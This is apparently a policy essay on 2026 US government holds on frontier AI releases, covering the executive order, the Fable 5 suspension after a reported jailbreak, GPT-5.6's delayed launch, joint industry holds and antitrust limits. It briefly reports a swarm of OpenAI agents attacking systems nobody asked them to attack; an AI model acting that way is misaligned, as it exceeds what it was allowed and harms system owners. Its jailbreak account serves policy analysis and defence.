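Lawfare reported that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before it began, with some executives already flying to Washington. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in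 AI*, 2026).

On paper, the draft could not have reduced the United States' lead, because developers could decline to take part. But BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, said the industry feared that a voluntary review would later become mandatory. Some officials had already compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides which drugs Americans can buy.

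Twelve days later, Trump privately signed an almost identical order. It cut the 90-day period to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies should consult. Cooksey called the shorter period a minor win for the industry and thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight.

### What the 30 days cover

The signed executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The law firm Latham & Watkins reads it the same way in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Press reports, however, usually describe the 30 days as a review before public release, as Forlini (2026) does in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly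 release AI model evaluation framework*.

A developer that follows Trump's order first shares a model with the government, then with trusted partners the two have chosen together, and finally with the public. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before the public gets it, so that period could be a day or six months. The government's 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could take part and offer it only a week.

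During the first stage, the government can look for flaws in its own systems while Apple, Google and the maintainers of Linux wait for access to the model. If agencies started repairs immediately and halved the number of vulnerable systems every 60 days, as in the earlier example, they would repair 29% of them in 30 days, compared with 65% in the 90 days in the May draft. The shorter period, a minor win for the industry, would therefore more than halve the repairs the government could make before anyone else outside the company received the model.

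Other parts of the order deal directly with hardening. Trump gave the agencies responsible for military and classified systems 30 days to make cyber defense a priority. He told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies would coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate. These deadlines were for starting work, not finishing repairs. CISA's patching directive, for example, gave agencies until December 7 to comply, long after any 30-day review would have ended.

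The order also states that "nothing in this section" authorizes a licensing or permit requirement for new models, which leaves untouched any powers the government has under other laws. Just Security points out that Trump could not have created a licensing system by executive order without a supporting statute. Ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used an existing statute against Anthropic.

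### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and gave vetted defenders Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, showed officials a report by its researchers on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on June 12, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat in any detail. Anthropic kept them online. A directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and customers had lost access by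 about 10 p.m.

Lutnick's directive required a license before any foreign person could use the models, whether abroad or in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Commerce has often used this kind of directive, called an "is-informed" letter, to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of such a letter to control AI models and access to them unprecedented.

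The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

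Anthropic has the stronger case on the narrow question of whether Fable 5 gave Amazon anything an attacker could not get elsewhere. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a great deal of money at stake, but its claim is specific, other researchers could repeat the test, and the security leaders who signed Stamos's letter had reached a similar conclusion. The government has published no evidence to the contrary.

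Officials may have had the broader worry that if Amazon could report one way past the safeguards two days after the launch, someone else might soon find a more serious one. Anthropic expected researchers to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the directive by fixing the problem or pausing access.

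Another official gave a reason that did not depend on the jailbreak. The official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration to ensure that the government's national security apparatus was "hardened enough". That could happen within a few weeks, according to the official, who is quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The official was therefore describing a government hold for cyber hardening, although the systems to be hardened were the government's own.

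### The terms of return

The end of the hold had little to do with hardening. On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organizations, and on June 30 he lifted the license requirement altogether. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. In his letter, quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, Lutnick explained that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

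Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research.

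None of these published terms depended on how many government systems were still vulnerable. Officials may have decided privately that the most important systems were safe, since their deadline for prioritizing them was July 2. But in the 60-day example, 18 days is enough to repair only about 19% of vulnerable systems.

The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find flaws. Some American organizations lost it for two weeks, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners when Fable 5 returned. If the directive was meant to give defenders time, it would have worked better if it had let them keep Mythos 5 and withdrawn only Fable 5 from the public.

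Anthropic's proposed answer to future disputes was a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would have four parts:

| Criterion | What would make a jailbreak more serious |
| --- | --- |
| Gain in capability | The user gets help that existing tools cannot provide |
| Breadth | The technique works for many kinds of attack |
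| Ease of use | One or two attempts are enough |
| Ease of discovery | The technique is already widely known |

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. The government could reasonably disagree, but the two sides would be arguing about the same questions. They had no such scale on June 12, and the government's own procedure was minimal. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

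### GPT-5.6 waits for two weeks

In late June, the White House offices for cyber policy and science policy asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

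Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. On June 26, OpenAI opened a limited preview to about 20 organizations, according to the law firm Steptoe. The list was secret and nobody could apply to join it.

The government's request probably accounts for the delay. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch for June 26, and OpenAI judged that its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. OpenAI did have some reasons of its own for caution. It had used 700,000 GPU hours to attack its safeguards, and it planned two more weeks of human testing before general release.

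CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
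| --- | --- | --- |
| How the government acted | Export-control directive | Request |
| When | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Who had access | No customers for two weeks, then some American organizations | About 20 organizations at first |
| What came before general release | A new classifier, CAISI tests and promises about future launches | CAISI tests and meetings |
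| Share of systems repaired in that time, in the 60-day example | 19% | 14% |

The last row assumes that defenders could work at full speed throughout, so it overstates how much both holds helped, especially the first, when defenders also lost access to the model. GPT-5.6's preview was better designed for hardening, but outsiders can't tell whether its 20 or so users maintained important software or were just good customers.

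### Is this licensing without a statute?

Critics argue that the United States now has a licensing system for frontier models, requiring companies to get permission before selling them, even though Congress never created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that Trump's June order set up involuntary preapproval under the name of voluntary testing, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it.

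The Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion from the sequence of events. The government showed it could take a company's best model off the market within hours. Two weeks later, OpenAI, a rival, agreed to the government's request. No law required it to, but every developer now knows what might follow a refusal. One person familiar with the directive told Axios that this awareness was its real effect, because "companies will not screw with the White House".

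OpenAI's decision fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. The company described its preview as voluntary, and a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Fable 5 disappeared. OpenAI also had good reasons to cooperate that were unrelated to fear, such as government business and the government's help with testing.

As a rough calculation, suppose a developer loses 13 days of sales if it agrees to a government request. If it refuses, it loses nothing unless the government issues a directive, in which case it loses 18 days. Counting only those days, the developer should refuse unless it thinks a directive is more than 72% likely. If it expects a directive to last six weeks, that threshold falls to 31%. OpenAI could not know in June how long Anthropic's suspension would last. A recall also angers customers who have already built the model into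 their work, so refusing is riskier than it would be if lost sales days were the only harm.

The legal basis for the threat is uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets Commerce control exports of emerging technologies important to national security, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. But a customer who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer from Anthropic's servers, not a copy of the model. An essay in the Harvard Law Review questions whether that counts as an export. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and Lutnick lifted the controls after 18 days, which left little time for a court to rule on their legality.

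Many critics don't object to the government having this power. Anthropic had already said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, and repeated this on the night it withdrew Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* asked for a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. An ordinary licensing system has published standards, gives reasons for refusals and lets companies appeal. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the 2026 arrangement "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

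Without published standards, it is also hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and was trying to have the company designated a "supply chain risk". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, could not tell whether the June directive was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. OpenAI received similar but gentler treatment two weeks later, which makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the whole explanation. Officials still might not have used a directive against a company they liked better.

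"Licensing" fairly describes the system for closed American models at about Mythos's level, since their developers now have strong reasons to wait for the government's agreement before release. But the government has not claimed a general power to require permission for releases, and it may lack one. A company that went to court might find that the system depends mostly on other companies' willingness to cooperate.

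### The unpublished framework

The June order called for a written framework by August 1 that could have answered some of these objections. Officials finished a seven-page document, dated July 31, and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4, but they have not published it.

People briefed at the White House described the framework to Axios. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form. Several parts of the government would be involved in the review, so no single office would be responsible for the result.

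Besides delaying deployment, a developer that followed the limits on employees would lose some of its own use of the model for a month, including in AI research. In return, the weights would be better protected while the model was still secret.

The framework doesn't cover open-weight models. It relies on companies that want to stay in the government's "good graces", a source said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and "China doesn't care about that." Moonshot could therefore publish Kimi K3.1 Pro in November without an American review. An American developer could in theory avoid the review by publishing its weights too, though it would give up much of the income from selling access. Officials couldn't recall published weights even if the framework covered them, but without that coverage the framework can delay attackers only until a comparable open model appears.

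Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework in August and sued for it on September 1. The group later narrowed its request, but on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records.

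Even without the documents, the list shows that 28 of the records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared to use a model before release. The messages run from June 25, the day before OpenAI's preview, to September 17, so officials were approving early users for at least 12 weeks, starting more than a month before the framework existed. Companies may still have chosen their own release dates, as the White House claims, but the government was deciding who could use a model before release.

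The government's reasons for secrecy also seem to have changed. In August, an official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said the White House wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" it, according to The Next Web. In October, the government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the framework, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. It withheld the draft too.

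Secrecy about the tests themselves is easier to defend, because revealing the threshold would show attackers what the government considers dangerous and let developers train models to score just below it. Neither reason applies to keeping secret how long a review takes, which office runs it or how to challenge a decision. Officials have also reduced what the public learns from testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June they told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews while they put the order into effect. CAISI still helped publish the July study of Kimi K3.

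### Speed and delay in the same government

Trump rejected a voluntary 90-day review in May because of the race with China, but in June his administration took the most capable American model off the market. The difference in scope makes these decisions less contradictory. The May draft would have created a standing process for every frontier developer, and the industry expected it to grow. The two holds in June each affected one company and lasted less than three weeks. A finished model loses little military value while its public release waits, so officials could impose a short hold without believing they were giving up the lead.

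Officials may also not have been following a single policy. The Commerce Department issued the directive against Anthropic without a formal review by other agencies, while two White House offices handled OpenAI. The camps that disagreed in May were still in the government, and the result may have depended on which officials acted first.

Trump's statements since then support either reading. In September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax", according to Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any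 form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The administration has acted more consistently than it has spoken. Officials accept delays of a few weeks for closed American models that they consider dangerous, and they want to decide case by case. They have not shown that they would wait for owners to patch their systems. Both holds ended after tests of the model and its safeguards, and the longer one lasted 18 days. In the earlier example, owners would need 37 weeks to patch 95% of systems.

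The secrecy makes even a short hold less useful for hardening. A water utility that knew a powerful model would reach the public in 30 days could bring forward its maintenance, hire a contractor or disconnect its most exposed equipment. Under the present arrangement, it learns about the review from a leak or the launch announcement.

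## Could rival companies agree to wait together?

Leading AI companies could give defenders much more time if they held back similar models together than if each waited alone. In 2026 they publicly discussed slowing down together, but none of their main proposals made a release depend on software repairs. Customers sued them over the talks within a week.

In the earlier example, a developer has three rivals, each of which takes 12 weeks on average to release a comparable model without adequate safeguards. The table shows how much time a hold would gain on average if some of those rivals also agreed to wait and no outsider released such a model first.

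| Rivals that also wait | Time bought by a 6-week hold | Time bought by a 12-week hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.1 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| One | 3.8 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| Two | 4.7 weeks | 7.6 weeks |
| All three | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

The last rival to join the 12-week hold adds more time than the first two combined, so it can ask for the most in return. It would also have the market to itself if it stayed out.

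### Terms of a joint hold

The members would need to agree on which models are dangerous enough to hold. They could use a test such as The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, and hold any model that completes it in at least 3 of 10 attempts without safeguards, as Mythos Preview did in April. But a fixed threshold goes out of date. Anyone can now download a Mythos-class model, so holding one back today would deprive attackers of very little. Comparing each new model with the best one already available to the public would make more sense. A government tester should run the comparison, since a company that wants to launch has a reason to test its own model gently.

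The companies would also need to agree on dates. Suppose company A finishes such a model on day 0, company B finishes a similar one on day 30, and the agreed wait is six weeks.

| Rule | A releases | B releases | A's head start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No hold | Day 0 | Day 30 | 30 days |
| Both release on the same date | Day 42 | Day 42 | None |
| Each waits six weeks | Day 42 | Day 72 | 30 days |

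Defenders get 42 days before the first release whether the companies share a release date or wait separately. A shared date eliminates A's head start, so a company that expects to finish first has a reason to refuse it. Separate waits preserve A's head start, but B then holds back its model for 30 days while customers, and perhaps attackers, can already use A's.

A fixed end date is easy to check but may come long before owners finish their repairs. Waiting until the repairs are finished would take 37 weeks in the earlier patching example. It seems more practical to set a fixed date but let every company release early if someone outside the agreement puts a comparable model on sale.

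Finally, the members need a reason to keep their word. In the earlier example, a company that secretly sold a model it had agreed to hold back would earn about $0.8 billion over six weeks, plus any business it took from the others. Each member could put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. If checks caught half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make cheating unprofitable. The other members would also need the right to release their own models as soon as someone confirmed a breach. Otherwise, they could lose customers to the cheating company for weeks.

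### Evaluators inside each company

On September 12, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. He gave the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety commitments, to report incidents and to examine how it trains models. He considers this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

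The same access would help evaluators check whether companies were keeping to a joint hold. They could compare the list of people allowed to use the held model with records of who did use it, and look for computing power or customer payments that they couldn't attribute to approved testing. A public launch would be obvious, but it would be harder to notice a company quietly giving the model to one large customer, perhaps under an older model's name.

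If evaluators read a random 1% of the sessions on a company's servers and recognize every forbidden session they see, their chance of finding at least one of *n* forbidden sessions is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 39% for 50 forbidden sessions and 95% for 300, a number a business customer could easily reach in a few days. This applies only to servers the evaluators know about. If a company ran the model in a rented data center and kept it off the records, the evaluators could read every session on the other servers and find nothing.

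Expanded internal use is harder to judge, because employees have permission to use the model. Evaluators could see the number of users rise, but might not be able to tell whether those people were testing the model's safety or using it to build the next one. A company could also train a smaller model on the held model's answers and sell that, bringing some of the held model's skill to market without releasing the model itself. And evaluators without a security clearance couldn't monitor a model's use in classified government work.

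Karpf doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as its staff to eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's funders match staff pay, the evaluators depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

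A joint hold could reduce this problem but not remove it. The members could pay evaluators from a common fund, bar them from taking jobs at a member company for two years, and treat it as a breach if a company withdraws their access. Each company's rivals would then have a strong interest in thorough checks. Evaluators could also tell the other members only whether a company was complying, not how strong its model was, so that their reports didn't give rivals a reason to hurry.

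### The proposals of 2026

Employees asked for ways for their companies to slow down together before their chief executives did. By July 28, 1,134 people from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the staff statement *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signers worry that AI will soon automate AI research, and they want the world to have the option of buying time to deal with the risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but they did not promise to delay anything themselves. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the necessary mechanisms before the government gets involved.

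Amodei's September plan has the same main concern. He wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company hosts outside evaluators.
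2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step comes closest to a joint hold, but it would limit how fast companies improve their models, so a company could comply and still sell each new model as soon as it was ready. Amodei wants the extra time mainly for work on alignment and safeguards. More secure models would reduce cyberattacks, but owners would still have to patch their machines.

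OpenAI had earlier taken a different view of who should decide, arguing that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, and that no single lab or interest group should decide the pace of AI. SecurityWeek quoted the OpenAI report in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*. A day after the report, Anthropic proposed that developers find a way to verify a global slowdown, so that nobody could use it to secretly get ahead.

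In September, however, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence", according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). OpenAI's two positions are compatible if Altman meant evaluators and similar checks, which a company can set up without agreeing with rivals on how fast to go.

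### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
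- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

Companies should also ensure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, and they agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the leading developers already had controls against cyberattacks, though these controls didn't always work.

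The accord creates no new legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

None of the terms that Mascellino and Deutscher describe concerns when to release a model. The cyber terms cover what a company's own models might do, so a signatory could meet all of them even if no water utility in the country had patched its systems.

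| Proposal or agreement | Main subject | What it would do for cyber hardening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff statement, July | Pace of automated AI research | Possibly buy time for security measures |
| Amodei's plan, September | Pace of AI progress | Give companies time to improve safeguards |
| OpenAI's position | Who sets the rules | Nothing directly |
| White House accord, September | Companies' internal controls | Reduce attacks by or through their own models |

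### Why an agreement could be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors almost automatically, including deals to fix prices or limit output. Rivals that agree not to sell a new product before a certain date are limiting output, at least for a while. A company may lawfully decide by itself to wait, and its rivals may independently do the same. The company takes a much bigger legal risk if it publicly invites its rivals to wait too and they accept.

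Four customers accused the AI companies of doing that. On September 18 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rely almost entirely on public statements. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", beginning with Amodei's essay and the other leaders' replies. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

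Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could hold certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs cite this request as evidence that he knew the legal risk, and they cite Altman's decision not to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent. They accept that AI development may need to slow for safety, but say the companies' agreement would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the companies.

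The plaintiffs may struggle to show what the companies agreed to restrict, since the statements Stan describes don't specify a speed, a date or a product to delay. A joint hold would give future plaintiffs a much easier case, because its members would have to write down a release date.

An agreement to delay releases might still violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and claimed that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A delay for cyber hardening would also be hard to defend because many of the people it protects, such as hospital patients, never buy an AI model. American courts are generally reluctant to excuse harm to a product's customers on the grounds that other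 people benefit.

*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that American competition specialists feared a collective slowdown would be an illegal agreement. A legal agreement would be no easier to reach in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

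### Ways to make a joint hold lawful

Not every safety discussion needs an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one "a ruse" and argue that they can structure safety talks without it. For many subjects this is convincing. Back in 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Rivals may also lobby together for a new law. Agreeing on release dates is much riskier, and would probably need one of the following:

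| Government role | How it would help | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Justice Department review letter | Officials state whether they intend to sue over a proposed agreement | Customers can still sue |
| Agreement under the Defense Production Act | Members get a defense against antitrust lawsuits | The government has to sponsor and supervise it |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Members can agree on whatever it covers | Congress has to pass it |
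| Separate order to each company | The companies don't have to agree on anything | Officials need legal authority to give the order |

The Defense Production Act fits cyber hardening well because its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. In 2020 the government used the act to let medical suppliers cooperate during the pandemic. For a joint delay, the attorney general would have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition could achieve the same purpose. A six-week hold with a published end date would be easier to defend on that test than an open-ended limit on AI progress.

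Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the customers sued in September.

Trump administration officials have been hostile to the idea. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). After companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the administration accused them of "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competition (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

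Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, since a cartel would also like permission to limit development. But the two requests are compatible, because a company might want both a binding rule for everyone and permission to cooperate until Congress passes one.

The same administration showed in June that it could delay releases without an agreement between rivals. If officials gave several companies the same release date, the companies would face less antitrust risk than if they had chosen it together, provided the government really made the decision.

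### Would the leaders entrench themselves?

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic already uses the tests and audits that Amodei wants the government to require of everyone, so requiring them would cost its competitors more.

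Conservative critics have made a similar complaint about Amodei's proposals, which could restrict open-source models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market.

A joint hold wouldn't necessarily help the leader. In the example above, company A would lose its entire 30-day head start under a shared release date. Smaller companies whose models fall below the threshold could keep selling them and would face no new competition from the leaders for six weeks. The rules are more likely to hurt small companies if they also require every developer to pay for evaluators, auditors and isolated computers, since a small company has fewer sales to cover those costs. Limiting these requirements to models above the threshold would help, as would a fixed end date.

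Amodei has also asked governments to make other frontier companies host evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November outline for legislation would leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to propose that. Karpf's point about revising the rules is harder to answer. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause when the promise became inconvenient, and a private agreement would let several companies drop their promises together.

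Someone outside the companies would therefore have to control the threshold and the penalties. Karpf wants regulators to control both, and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's view that the agency could already be much tougher on AI companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The assembly could decide how much risk the public should accept in exchange for earlier access. It would probably be too slow to decide whether a particular model should go on sale next month, so a technical agency would still have to apply the assembly's rules.

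### Developers outside the agreement

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American. If the frontier developers among them held back their models together, how long they could wait would depend mainly on how soon an outsider caught up. Open-weight Chinese models took roughly 16 to 30 weeks to match Mythos Preview, so a joint hold of six or even 12 weeks could probably have lasted as planned in 2026, but a nine-month hold could not have.

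A company that stays out of a joint delay can profit by selling to customers who are waiting for the members' new models. This gives each company a reason to praise the agreement without joining it. The members could punish outsiders, for example by jointly refusing to sell them cloud computing, but a boycott by competitors could itself break antitrust law. A government could require every developer that sells in its country to wait, but it couldn't stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

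Chinese developers would have little reason to join an agreement written by their American rivals. Amodei's essay mentioned slowing China's progress as well as making AI safer, according to a news report quoted on Slashdot. Chinese state media dismissed the call for a slowdown as a response to Chinese competition. Any delay that included China would need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments.

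## Could regulators make release wait for certified cyber readiness?

A government that delays a release has to decide what would end the delay. If it requires a model-safety test, the developer can pass by improving the model and its safeguards. In a readiness test, officials would check whether hospitals, water utilities and software makers have repaired enough of their systems, and the developer controls very few of those repairs.

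The main American AI laws and bills either use a model-safety test or require only reports and audits. Regulators could add a readiness test, but it would need a modest target and a firm deadline. Otherwise the slowest repairs could hold up a release for most of a year.

The two tests can overlap, because a model can do more harm when more machines are unpatched. An official judging whether a model is too dangerous might therefore consider how secure the country's hospitals are. The tests differ in whether the wait ends when cyber defenses improve or when the model's safeguards do. In June 2026 an American official said the government itself had to be "hardened enough" for models at Mythos's level, but Fable 5 returned after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

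### What existing laws allow

| Law | What large developers must do | Power over the release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model by launch day | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same, and file a disclosure statement | Only if the developer hasn't filed the statement or paid a fee |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Much the same, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | None |
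| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

A developer can meet SB 53's reporting rule on the day it launches a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, where a new model adds 10% to Anthropic's revenue, the extra sales would cover that fine in less than two hours.

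New York came closer to controlling releases. The original RAISE Act of December 2025 banned large developers from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments in March 2026 removed the ban, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Developers will still need a current disclosure statement to offer a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers details such as the company's owners and addresses.

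Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are yearly and not tied to launches, so a developer could release several models between audits. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

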